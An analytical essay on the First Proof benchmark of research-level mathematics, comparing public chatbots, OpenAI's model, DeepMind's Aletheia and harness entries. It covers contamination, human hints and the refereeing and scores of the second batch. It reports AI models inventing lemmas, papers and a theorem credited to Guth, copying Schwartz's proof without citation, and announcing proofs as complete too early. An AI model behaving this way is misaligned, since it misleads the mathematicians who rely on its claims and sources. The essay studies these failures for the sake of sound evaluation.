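In other attempts, a model started from the claim that Hairer's distribution is equivalent to a simpler one called the free field, then reasoned correctly to the wrong answer. The claim is true in two dimensions but false in three, so closely related published work may have made the answer worse by supplying a correct fact that the model used where it doesn't apply.

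To complete the sketch, a model could also have used a 2024 preprint by Hairer, S. Kusuoka and H. Nagoji. Hairer's solution relies heavily on this preprint, and two of its technical lemmas are very similar to lemmas there. Although the outline and many of the techniques were online, neither model produced a proof.

### Questions with a solved relative

Question 5 came closest to being a third success. It concerns the slice filtration, a way of sorting certain objects in topology into layers. In 2018, Hill and Yarnall published a theorem for telling which layers an object can belong to. In the question, Blumberg asks for a version that covers a family of such filtrations, with the 2018 result as a special case.

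The best answers from both models gave an essentially correct definition and theorem. Their proofs followed the outline of the 2018 paper. The human proof does too, and Blumberg and his co-authors describe it as "essentially that of" the earlier theorem. But the models skipped or garbled some details. For example, ChatGPT used a term from Hill and Yarnall without defining it. Some other attempts cited lemmas that don't exist, and one credited the result to a paper it had made up.

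On Question 3, the models sometimes substituted a related problem whose solution was already published. Williams had asked for a random process whose long-run behaviour matches a formula built from "interpolation" polynomials. Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already found such a process for the ordinary versions of those polynomials. In their process, particles sit on a ring, and a particle that starts moving displaces weaker ones until one of them reaches an empty spot.

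Williams's new solution, with Houcine Ben Dali, keeps this process as its first stage and adds a second stage, in which the empty spot left behind moves around the ring. A model that gave the old process therefore had part of the answer, but presented it as the solution to a different question. Other answers used the standard method that Williams had tried to exclude, sometimes after replacing the forbidden polynomials with an equivalent formula from another of her papers with Ben Dali.

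A similar swap was possible in Question 2. Nelson asked for a single object, W, that works for every member of a large family, but some answers constructed a different W for each member. This easier version has a well-known solution, and some of the answers included an admission that they solved a weaker problem.

ChatGPT's best attempt at Question 2 was much better. It found a suitable W and, like Nelson, reduced the question to showing that a certain integral isn't zero. It then tried to make the integrand constant wherever the integrand isn't zero. This doesn't work in general, even in the smallest case, which was already well understood. For larger cases, Booker, Krishnamurthy and Lee had published a similar result in 2020, but their result averages over many shifted copies of an object, while Nelson's uses just one.

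For Question 7, Fowler had already proved a related result in a doctoral thesis. It showed that a certain kind of space can't exist when its group of symmetries contains an element of odd order, such as a rotation that returns to the start after three turns. Weinberger asked about elements of order two, such as a reflection. The AI proofs used only two general properties of the space. According to Weinberger, Fowler's own paper constructs examples that have both properties, so no proof that relies on them alone can succeed.

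Searching didn't prevent the mistake, since the answers to Question 7 from both prompts contain the same false statement. The statement is about the Lefschetz number, a count that normally helps to show whether a map leaves any point where it was. Weinberger's counterexample is to slide the whole number line along. Every point moves, so the count should be zero, but it is −1 under the definition in the AI answers.

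Question 4 is more distantly related to a known result. It gives a rule for combining two polynomials and asks for an inequality about how far apart the combined polynomial's roots are. When each polynomial has two roots, the inequality is an equality and amounts to Pythagoras' theorem. If the roots of one are 3 apart and those of the other 4 apart, the roots of the combined polynomial are 5 apart.

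The general case resembles the Stam inequality, a classical result about adding two independent random quantities, for which Blachman published a proof in 1965. ChatGPT tried to follow Blachman's plan, and the human proof also ends with his argument. But one step of that argument relies on the joint behaviour of the two random quantities, which has no obvious equivalent for polynomials. The human proof fills this gap using a theorem published in 2001 about a special class of polynomials. ChatGPT found no way to fill it. It also never used the fact that the combined polynomial's roots are all real, and the inequality can fail without this condition.

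Neither Spielman nor Abouzaid mentions a published result related to his question, although Spielman's proof of Question 6 adapts a known technique. The models still did fairly well on Abouzaid's Question 8, which is whether a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces can be smoothed. The two best answers smoothed the surface near each corner with essentially the same argument as Abouzaid's, but made errors in combining these local smoothings. Abouzaid thought the errors could be repaired with a lot of extra calculation.

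### What the pattern shows

The table lists the closest material the authors mention for each question. "Published analogue" ranges from a theorem that needed one more index to a classical inequality about something else.

| No. | Type of material | Closest work mentioned | Best AI answer in the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sketch online | Note on Hairer's homepage | Cited the sketch as a full proof |
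| 2 | Published analogue | Averaged version by Booker, Krishnamurthy and Lee | Good start, false key step |
| 3 | Published analogue | Process for the ordinary polynomials | Standard recipe that the question excluded |
| 4 | Published analogue (distant) | Stam inequality | Followed the old plan but couldn't complete it |
| 5 | Published analogue | Hill and Yarnall's theorem | Right theorem, flawed proof |
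| 6 | None reported | None | Only the easy upper bound |
| 7 | Published analogue | Fowler's theorem for odd order | Relied on a false statement |
| 8 | None reported | None | Flawed but repairable |
| 9 | Published analogue | Kileel's three-index theorem | Correct |
| 10 | Key idea published | Generalized vec trick | Correct, and faster than the author's |

Blumberg remarked that the two solved problems were the ones close to existing literature. Both were, but the models also failed on several questions closely related to published work. Eight of the ten questions had something related online. If the two solved questions had been picked at random, both would have been among those eight about 62% of the time. The pattern is therefore almost no evidence that published material explains the two successes.

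The link looks stronger if the group is narrowed to questions 1, 5, 9 and 10, which arguably had the most useful material online. If the two successes were random, both would fall among those four only about 13% of the time. But anyone choosing this group already knows which questions the models solved, and that could easily influence the choice. Ten questions are too few to settle whether the link is real.

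The models failed to solve Questions 1 and 5 even though the main idea for each was online, so access to the idea was not enough. They also came closer to a proof on Question 8 than on Question 7, although work related to Question 7 had been published. Success seems to have depended on how much work remained after a model had found the relevant material. On Question 10, the known trick supplied most of the solution and a short calculation could confirm that it worked, but the sketch for Question 1 left out nearly all of the technical details.

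The authors also had more reason to look for sources for some questions than for others. Kolda found the 2016 paper because a chatbot had given her a correct answer that she didn't recognise. The team's own trials produced no correct answer to Question 6 or 8 that they could trace in this way, so "none reported" may just mean that the authors haven't found the right paper. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT 5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that people have several times found earlier solutions to Erdős problems that were thought to be open.

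Researchers could test the paper's effect more directly by giving Question 9 many times to a model with no web access and a training cutoff before Kileel's 2024 paper, then repeating the runs with the paper attached. If the model succeeded only when it had the paper, the paper would account for much of its success. The February trials can't show how much the paper helped because every run used a model that might already have trained on it.

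### Contamination by degrees

As far as anyone knows, none of the ten questions was contaminated in the strict sense that its complete answer was online. But if any useful published technique counts as contamination, nearly every question in mathematics is contaminated. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, treats contamination as a matter of degree. He lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the things that announcements of AI results often leave out, along with the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing used.

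Adamczewski and Bloom describe one end of this scale as a model reproducing a solution from its training data. Towards the other end, they say, the model applies or recombines known results in ways that can count as genuine research.

Scientific American reports that AI tools had helped solve about 100 Erdős problems, mostly through a "souped-up literature search". In many other cases, the models combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

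In January 2026, Tao wrote about a borderline case in which nobody had found the AI's result in the literature, but people had found similar results there with similar proofs. He still regarded it as evidence of a real increase in the tools' abilities. The answers to Questions 9 and 10 were similarly close to earlier work, and it would be odd to think less of them for that.

The best argument for counting such answers as real mathematics is that the human authors also built on earlier work. Blumberg's proof follows Hill and Yarnall, Hairer's builds on a 2024 preprint, and Spielman's adapts a method from a 2012 paper. If adapting a known proof disqualified an answer, several official solutions would fail too. A mathematician who needs a lemma also doesn't much care whether its proof adapts an old one, as long as it is correct.

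This argument is convincing about usefulness but less convincing about the test's purpose. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to separate the ability to solve problems from the ability to search, and an answer that adapts a closely related paper uses both. Such an answer is weak evidence of how the same system would do on a question with nothing similar in print. Only Questions 6 and 8 even appear to be of that kind, and the models solved neither in the team's trials. In the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues also found that AI systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results.

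Readers can also judge how much is new more easily in a human answer than in an AI one. Blumberg names the theorem that his proof generalises, so anyone can compare the two. The AI answer to Question 10 gave no source for its main idea, so Kolda had to guess what to search for, and she wasn't sure that the paper she found was the only source.

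## What could the February results show without supervision or formal grading?

Keeping the ten answers secret until 13 February stopped solvers from copying them, but it couldn't show whether an AI system or a person had found the ideas in a submitted proof. If a mathematician sees that a draft's main approach won't work and suggests a different one, they have contributed to the result, even if the AI system writes every word of the final version.

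Under the rule in the project's FAQ, an AI system had answered a question if it autonomously produced a rigorous, properly cited proof. The system "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of the problem. But nobody enforced this rule. Solvers ran their own systems, and the organisers could only encourage them to share transcripts. When Abouzaid and colleagues compared the first two batches in June, they listed the autonomy of the February systems as "Not verified".

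The rule was also ambiguous. Feng and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who asks an AI system to clarify a technical point, as referees often do with human authors. The request may contain no mathematical ideas, but only an expert would know which point was weak enough to ask about. They also note that the rule didn't seem to stop an expert from running a system many times and submitting the best answer.

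Choosing the best of several answers can raise a score a lot. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of proving a lemma on each independent attempt. Someone who runs it five times and can recognise a correct proof will have one 67% of the time, without giving the system any mathematical help.

### OpenAI's week

OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. James Lee, a researcher at the company, tried it on the questions the weekend after the launch, and it solved Questions 9 and 10, the same two that public chatbots had solved in the organisers' trials. Training continued during the week, and later versions produced a proof for Question 6 and, two days after that, one for Question 4. The company thought both proofs were probably correct.

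OpenAI disclosed that its staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some questions they chose the best of a few attempts.

At least one prompt contained a substantial hint. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) quotes the words "Try using a BSS barrier type argument" from the prompt for Question 6, Spielman's question about light sets. BSS stands for Joshua Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, the last two of whom were on the First Proof team. In a barrier argument, a mathematician builds an object one piece at a time and keeps it away from a forbidden limit by controlling a quantity that would grow without bound near that limit. Spielman's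 own proof, which proceeds vertex by vertex, works in a similar way.

The quoted words are hard to dismiss, even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and so had a reason to draw attention to the hint. Perhaps the model had the barrier idea in an earlier attempt and a researcher told it to return to that idea, which would fit OpenAI's description of retried strategies. Even then, a person who knew the field would have chosen the right strategy, which is a large part of solving such a problem.

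It's harder to say how much people helped with the other questions. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers didn't keep clear transcripts. They later described a prompting method that they said would give similar results without human intervention, but they had tested it on only one of the proofs.

Because OpenAI's model was still in training, different versions solved Question 4 and Question 9. No single version achieved OpenAI's total, and outsiders couldn't rerun any of them. A model in training is also the only kind of system whose training data could have been contaminated during the eight-day window, since its developer could in principle have added new text, though there is no sign that OpenAI did.

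OpenAI at first thought its answers to Questions 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called the attempt a "side-sprint" and admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". By 20 February OpenAI had dropped Question 2 from the list. Public chatbots had already solved Questions 9 and 10, so the evidence that the new model was better comes from Questions 4, 5 and 6. The model had a strong hint for Question 6.

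### Aletheia's two attempts

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an agent built on the company's Gemini models. One part writes a candidate proof and another checks it. Feng and colleagues pasted the questions from the First Proof file into Aletheia without changing a word. They didn't reply to the agent's answers, even to ask about steps they couldn't follow.

Another Gemini model, given a fixed prompt to act as a journal referee, then reviewed each answer. It could pass a proof, reject it or rewrite it to fix small faults. It rejected one answer to Question 3 and rewrote two others, all without human help.

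The team ran two versions of the agent, A and B, on different underlying models. Both offered answers to the same six questions. For the other four, they either reported finding no solution or ran out of time. Experts eventually judged four of A's answers correct (2, 5, 9 and 10) and five of B's (2, 7, 8, 9 and 10), though they disagreed about Question 8. DeepMind's published total of six counts the better answer to each question.

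Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose between the versions. A mathematician with only one version and no expert to consult would have received four or five good proofs mixed with one or two bad ones.

Outsiders also have to trust the team's count of its attempts, because nobody from First Proof was there to check it. The team had started a third version but stopped it to save computing costs, after that version had answered Questions 2 and 9. The team took care to keep to two attempts per question, waiting until the evening of 13 February to run version B on Questions 2, 5 and 9 and not reading the results until after the deadline.

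Giving no answer to some questions, as Aletheia did, is useful in itself. OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions and thought about half were probably right, so a mathematician would have had to check all ten. InfoQ (2026) overlooked the unanswered questions when it reported that experts approved "6 of the 10 proposed solutions", since Aletheia had proposed only six.

The agent's proof for Question 2 is probably the best evidence from February that an AI system could prove a research lemma by itself. Like ChatGPT in the organisers' trials, Version A first reduced the question to showing that a certain integral isn't zero, but it got past the step where ChatGPT failed. It assumed that the integral was zero for every member of a large family and deduced that a certain average would be both zero and positive, which is impossible. The integral must therefore be nonzero for at least one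 member. Every expert DeepMind consulted accepted the proof, and the team's only complaint was that two citations lacked theorem numbers.

### People directing several systems

Other solvers did not try to exclude human help. *A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) describes one person directing several copies of Anthropic's Claude, which wrote proofs, and OpenAI's Codex, which criticised them. The systems drafted answers to all ten questions in under two hours. The project ran for about 55 hours between 11 and 13 February, and most of the time after drafting went on finding and repairing gaps.

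Corneli published excerpts from the prompts and described a "coaching intervention" on Question 6. Readers can therefore judge the human contribution better than in OpenAI's case, although there was more human involvement in Corneli's.

The project's own grades were less reliable. Corneli treats Questions 1, 2, 3 and 8 as solved and fully checked. But even after more than two days of AI systems checking each other, the answer to Question 1 was wrong, the opposite of what Hairer and Peroni had proved. The argument compares Hairer's distribution with the free field, the same comparison that misled the chatbots in the organisers' trials. Corneli also left Questions 9 and 10 unfinished, although public chatbots had solved both.

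In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos also found that models tended to announce a complete proof too early. Their paper claims AI solutions to Questions 3 and 10, but those solutions were still being checked when it was written. Many of their prompts asked a model only to look for new strategies or to audit its proof ruthlessly. Such requests contain no mathematical ideas, so they may have satisfied the organisers' rule even though people were steering the work.

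Their notes also describe a kind of leak that encryption couldn't prevent. During the week, one model found a very recent write-up with a claimed proof of a theorem suspiciously close to the one it needed. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that another First Proof competitor had posted it. In response, they told the models not to use any references from 2026. If a model had used the write-up successfully, some of the credit would have belonged to the competitor's system or to whoever was guiding it.

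### Whose work predated the answers?

OpenAI posted its attempts at midnight Pacific Time on 14 February, one minute after the organisers' scheduled release. Nobody could read ten research proofs and rewrite them in a minute, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have copied them. OpenAI's account of the sprint gives the posting time but doesn't mention an earlier hash of the attempts. A hash still wouldn't have shown how much of the text came from human suggestions.

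DeepMind's email to the organisers, sent 52 minutes before the deadline, shows that its solutions existed by then and records the team's early misjudgements. In the email's table, DeepMind credited Aletheia with solving five questions. The team counted Question 7 as the sixth only after re-examining version B's proof.

Corneli's work was recorded in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files and links them with hashes. Altering an old version changes the hashes of all the later ones, but an outsider can detect this only with an earlier copy. Authors can also set each version's date. Corneli produced the final document on 17 February, four days after the answers came out. The wrong answer to Question 1 is better evidence that the work was independent, because anyone copying from the official solutions would presumably have corrected it.

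### Grading by public discussion

The organisers relied on mathematicians to reach a rough consensus by discussing the submitted proofs on Zulip, an online message board, instead of appointing referees. Moskowitz reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. Volunteers also choose what they read, so a proof may have drawn no criticism because nobody checked it.

Early judgements of the answers could be wrong. OpenAI initially called its answer to Question 2 likely correct, based on expert feedback, but changed its mind within a week after reading the organisers' comments and further analysis by other mathematicians.

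An error in version A's proof of Question 7 was particularly easy to overlook. The proof used the Euler characteristic, which for the surface of a cube is the number of corners minus edges plus faces, or 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Swapping every point on the cube with the one directly opposite moves every point. It also pairs up the corners, the edges and the faces, so there is an even number of each and the total is even. Version A relied on a more general rule, that the Euler characteristic must be even whenever a swap like this moves every point.

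The rule holds for shapes made of finitely many pieces. For infinite spaces, mathematicians have to define the Euler characteristic in another way, and the rule can fail. For example, a sphere with infinitely many dimensions has an Euler characteristic of 1, although swapping opposite points moves every point. That sphere isn't the kind of space in Question 7, but it shows why the rule needs a condition, and Version A never proved that its space met one.

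Aletheia's checker had accepted this proof. The referee prompt marked it as fixable, rewrote it and passed it with the error still there. DeepMind's mathematicians caught the mistake, but they also guessed that version B's correct proof for the same question was wrong, partly because it arrived late and they had little expertise in the area.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested how well AI could do this kind of checking, using 21 First Proof answers that experts had already judged, ten of them invalid. An AI system that checked each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed made false specialist claims in an orderly and plausible way.

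When Sun made the system spell out and justify each step, it rejected all 10 invalid proofs, but it also failed to approve three of the 11 valid ones. One of the three answered Question 7. The reason given for not approving it was that the groups in the question might not be linear, meaning expressible as groups of matrices. Specialists take it for granted that these groups are linear, so they wouldn't think to write it down.

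Human experts disagreed in a different way over version B's answer to Question 8. Three outside specialists approved it before the deadline. A mathematician at Google then raised doubts, so the team asked for more opinions and ended up with five in favour and two against. All seven agreed on the mathematics and had found no errors, but most thought parts of the argument were vague. They differed on whether the proof was "publishable after minor revisions", a standard that DeepMind had based on the organisers' comments but nobody had defined precisely.

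The table shows the results of the attempts. The OpenAI column gives the company's own assessment on 20 February, when several other answers were still under review. The last column gives Corneli's own grades.

| No. | Public chatbots | OpenAI | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | First Proof Sprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | No claim | No answer | No answer | Solved (in fact wrong) |
| 2 | Wrong | Withdrawn | Correct | Correct | Solved |
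| 3 | Wrong | No claim | No answer | No answer | Solved |
| 4 | Incomplete | Likely correct | No answer | No answer | Partial |
| 5 | Flawed | Likely correct | Correct | Misread question | Solved, partly checked |
| 6 | Incomplete | Likely correct | No answer | No answer | Partial |
| 7 | Wrong | No claim | Flawed | Correct | Solved, partly checked |
| 8 | Flawed | No claim | Inadequate | Correct (5 of 7 experts) | Solved |
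| 9 | Correct | Likely correct | Correct | Correct | Partial |
| 10 | Correct | Likely correct | Correct | Correct | Conditional |

OpenAI and DeepMind together claimed solutions to eight of the ten questions, all except 1 and 3. Moskowitz gives a more cautious total of at least six. A combined total overstates what any one system could do, for the same reason that choosing the best of several attempts does.

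### What ten questions can measure

Ten questions are too few to measure success rates precisely, even with perfect supervision and grading. Even if the questions had been a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for Aletheia's six out of ten would run from about 26% to 88%, overlapping heavily with the interval of about 3% to 56% for the public chatbots' two out of ten.

Two hypothetical systems that both solve 40% of such lemmas in the long run illustrate how wide these intervals are. On a set of ten, each has about a 17% chance of solving two or fewer and about a 17% chance of solving six or more. Equally good systems could therefore score two and six without very unusual luck.

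Comparing the systems question by question gives somewhat better evidence, because they were all given the same ten questions. Aletheia solved the two that the public chatbots solved, plus four more. If Aletheia and the chatbots were equally good, each of those four would be equally likely to favour either side, and all four would favour Aletheia only one time in 16. That suggests a real improvement, but it's hardly conclusive, especially since DeepMind chose the better of two answers.

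The same comparison can't show whether Aletheia or OpenAI's model is better. Only Aletheia solved Questions 2, 7 and 8, and only OpenAI's model solved 4 and 6, which is as even a split as five questions allow.

To estimate a success rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points, a tester would need about 90 questions, nine times as many as First Proof had. That would take many contributors, since the organisers thought a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

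A small set of problems is much better for showing that AI systems can sometimes prove new lemmas without help than for measuring how often they succeed. One proof is enough to show this if it is correct and the system worked alone. Aletheia's answer to Question 2 does well on both counts, although the evidence that it worked alone comes from DeepMind. OpenAI's answer to Question 6 may be just as correct, but because of the hint, it is weaker evidence of what the model could have done by itself.

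The organisers never claimed that the February results would settle these matters. "We are thinking of this as an experiment," Abouzaid told Scientific American, adding that the goal was to get feedback. In their original paper, Abouzaid and colleagues had asked which prompts worked best, what form answers should take and how to grade them, to help design the later benchmark.

That is a fair defence of the organisers, who didn't publish a ranking of the systems, but it is less helpful in interpreting the scores that companies announced and the press repeated. Abouzaid said the team hadn't expected AI companies to take the challenge so seriously or put so much work into it, which may explain why it had set so few rules for them.

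## How did the second and third batches tighten the design?

After February, the organisers stopped relying on solvers to supervise themselves. For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every AI system on machines they controlled, had experts referee the answers, and did not publish the questions until 10 June 2026, after the grading.

Seventeen mathematicians from outside the original team contributed the ten problems, and their proofs could run to eight pages instead of five. An expert referee checked each human solution before the tests. Contributors had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September.

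### Screening without leaving a copy

The February trials had left copies of the questions on AI companies' servers, so the authors agreed to discuss their problems with AI systems only under zero data retention. From 23 to 30 April, they tested the candidate problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit.

The organisers wanted to know whether a model could understand each problem, whether a standard method would solve it, and whether a nearby published proof would answer it. The screening led them to drop two candidates that were contaminated by published work rather than by a leaked solution. A model immediately reduced one to a result in the literature. For the other, an AI search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly, and the problem's author asked to withdraw the problem.

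The privacy rule prevented the authors from screening with GPT-5.5 Pro, because the model wasn't available with zero data retention. Three of the four systems in the final test relied on that model, so if it could find a published shortcut that the weaker models missed, nobody would know until the test.

Leaving GPT-5.5 Pro out of the screening also avoided biasing the test against it. The model later solved five of the ten problems. If the organisers had screened with it and discarded every problem it solved, it would have scored close to zero however good it was. Something like this may have happened to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind Princeton's entry. None of the screening models had solved any of the ten final problems in April, so Princeton's system started with questions its own base model had already failed.

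Zero data retention doesn't stop people from talking about the problems. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes helping to develop candidate problems at the organisers' workshop and writing notes about the experience while there. Gilbert showed the notes to a few colleagues but published them only on the day of the results, and was still unsure then whether contributors were allowed to say if their problems had been chosen.

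### Predictions on the record

Each author also wrote a statement before the tests, explaining what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. These pre-registered statements stop authors from revising their assessments once they know the results, for example by deciding that a problem was routine because a chatbot solved it.

Sam Payne and Jidong Wang contributed a problem about matroids, which are structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra. They guessed that a good AI system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction, and a 40–50% chance of verifying the construction properly. None of the four systems produced a complete proof.

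The authors' estimates of their own effort were a poor guide to what AI would find difficult. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months on the work behind Problem 6, yet two systems solved the problem without significant errors. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which had taken Larry Guth about two weeks using only a third of his working time.

A statement can also be wrong about how new a problem is. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński needed several days to solve Problem 1, which they described as avoiding the standard methods. One referee pointed out that an expert who knew certain recent papers could have solved it in a few hours. Three systems solved it, and referees suspected that at least two of them had drawn on those papers without citing them.

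Sucharit Sarkar's Problem 7 is more useful for judging contamination, because it depends on a definition that Sarkar and two colleagues had only just invented. They expected the hard part to be understanding the definition. Once they understood it, they spent two or three hours trying to prove a false statement and then found a counterexample almost at once. All four systems found counterexamples too. The problem was easy by research standards, but the systems can't have learned the definition from a paper.

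### Running the tests

Nobody could check how much human help the February systems had received, so for the second batch the organisers accepted only code they could run themselves.

A system could be a single model with a prompt, or a harness, which is software that calls one or more models many times to draft, check and revise an answer. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs without further human input. The organisers did not limit its computing, but it had to keep a log, and its developers had to let the organisers publish the code and all its output.

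For each system, the organisers rented a fresh machine, copied over the code and the questions, and shut the machine down afterwards. The programs could call AI models and fetch material such as research papers, but the developers could not connect to them during the run. This made it practically impossible to give a hint like the one OpenAI gave its model for Question 6 in February. OpenAI's entry, GPT-5.5 Pro, got the same general prompt for every problem.

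Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", which seems fair. The questions had to leave the organisers' machines during the test because the models ran on their providers' servers. The ordinary retention terms presumably applied to GPT-5.5 Pro. But the organisers published everything within two weeks, so a company that kept a copy had little time to make use of it.

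This control kept some of the strongest systems out of the test. Entrants could use only models that were open to the public on 28 May. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers turned down offers to test a cutting-edge internal model. 王 (2026) adds in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* that the rule excluded Google's Aletheia, which had done very well in February, and that OpenAI was the only large technology company to take part. The other three entries came from university teams.

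The June results therefore cover only systems that a mathematician with enough money could have used that month, and they probably understate what the companies could do in private. I think that limit was right for a test meant to inform mathematicians, since nobody outside a company can repeat a result from its internal model.

### Refereeing by journal standards

Thirty expert referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They received the AI answers under random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and two or three referees reviewed each answer. They rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. The first two ratings counted as passes.

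Nobody had defined "minor revisions" precisely in February, so the organisers now gave referees a test for answers with a mathematical gap. The revision was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the gap without having the correction checked, and major otherwise.

This seems to have worked well. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the individual recommendations. The referees agreed on whether the answer should pass in 38 of 39 cases. The exception was the UCLA system's answer to Problem 7, which two referees passed and one didn't. This agreement is impressive, even though the judgements weren't fully independent because the referees could ask each other mathematical questions.

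The anonymity was less complete. One referee complained that an answer to Problem 2 cited two older papers on the subject but not the referee's own. That paper was by Richard Schwartz, who wrote the problem, so he was evidently grading answers to his own question. He was well placed to recognise borrowed ideas, but he may have found it hard to be neutral about an answer that didn't credit him.

Referees also had to pass a correct proof even if it was badly written or cited its sources poorly. The UCLA system's answer to Problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and the reviewers agreed that the answer fell below publication standards, but it still got "minor revisions". A pass in June therefore means that the mathematics was right or easily fixed, though a journal might still have rejected the paper.

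### The June scores

The four systems produced 39 answers, of which 17 passed. Every problem except 4, 8 and 10 had at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil is the IMProofBench team's harness, and Momus is Princeton's.

| No. | Field | ProofCouncil | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
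| 3 | Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | Random differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6 | Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8 | Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
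| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| | Passes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Press reports differed slightly on the top system's score. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported six out of ten, which matches the table. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported "six or seven". The possible seventh is probably Problem 6, which ProofCouncil never answered because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have produced a flawless proof, since it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem.

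GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry. ProofCouncil might well have scored seven if it had also been given a retry, but it was close to its 24-hour limit, so giving it one would have raised a different question of fairness.

One of ProofCouncil's six passes was for a partial answer. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. Even the human authors had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a known conjecture about sums. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that the referees thought was new. The referees had good reason to pass this answer, but calling the problem "solved" is generous.

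王 ranks UCLA second and OpenAI third, although the two systems passed the same five problems. They differed more clearly in cost. The UCLA harness cost $4,799 in computing, while its base model, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost $117 on its own. ProofCouncil, also based mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, cost $3,186 and passed one more problem.

Momus's single pass is weak evidence about Princeton's approach, because its developers found signs that at least four model calls had failed and corrupted the run.

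ProofCouncil's best result was on Problem 5, which concerns a heat equation with random noise and a sharp push whenever the temperature is zero. The question is whether the system can have more than one stable long-run pattern. The three human authors took four or five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil found a different proof that also established a somewhat stronger result. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless. It drew on published techniques but wasn't a copy of a similar proof.

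On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro made up a theorem that amounted to the answer and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, the problem's author. The referees rejected the proof. If the paper had contained that theorem, the problem would have been contaminated.

### The paper Möbius band

Problem 2 shows why referees who knew the literature were so useful. It's based on a question about Möbius bands, which you can make by giving one end of a paper strip a half twist and taping it to the other end. If the strip is too short for its width, the paper can't make the turn without passing through itself.

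In 1977, Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. Mathematicians already knew how to make bands only slightly longer than that. Schwartz worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025.

For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper strip with a strip of triangles, each with its corners on the strip's two long edges. Placing the strip in three-dimensional space must shorten each triangle's side along the strip's edge and lengthen its two sides across the strip. The problem is to prove that √3 is still the limit.

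Ordinary paper can't stretch or shrink, so Schwartz's theorem about paper doesn't cover this case. A solver had to either invent a new proof or recognise that the old one was relevant, understand it, and adapt it to the triangles. In his pre-registered statement, Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew his paper could do this fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct AI solution that didn't resemble his own.

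Schwartz starts by finding two straight lines across the strip that end up at right angles in space, in the same plane and without crossing. Their lengths restrict the shape of the piece of strip between them, and plane geometry then shows that the strip must be longer than √3 times its width. The second half of the solution constructs bands that come as close to this limit as anyone wants.

All four AI systems followed the outline of the 2025 paper. ProofCouncil adapted parts of it line by line, including the terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA system used the same four labels and cited two much older works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz. GPT-5.5 Pro cited Schwartz only as background for the second half of its proof, although the first half followed his argument. The referees passed these three proofs.

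Momus was the only system to rely explicitly on Schwartz's theorem, and it failed. It applied the theorem as if the triangles behaved like paper, and so assumed most of what it was supposed to prove.

Abouzaid and colleagues commented that a human who submitted answers like the successful ones "would have been flagged for plagiarism". The passes are still evidence of real ability, because the systems had to adapt a difficult proof correctly to a new setting. ProofCouncil also built its bands from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees. But Schwartz estimated that the achievement is closer to what a good graduate student could do with Schwartz's paper on the desk than to solving a problem that had been open for almost 50 years.

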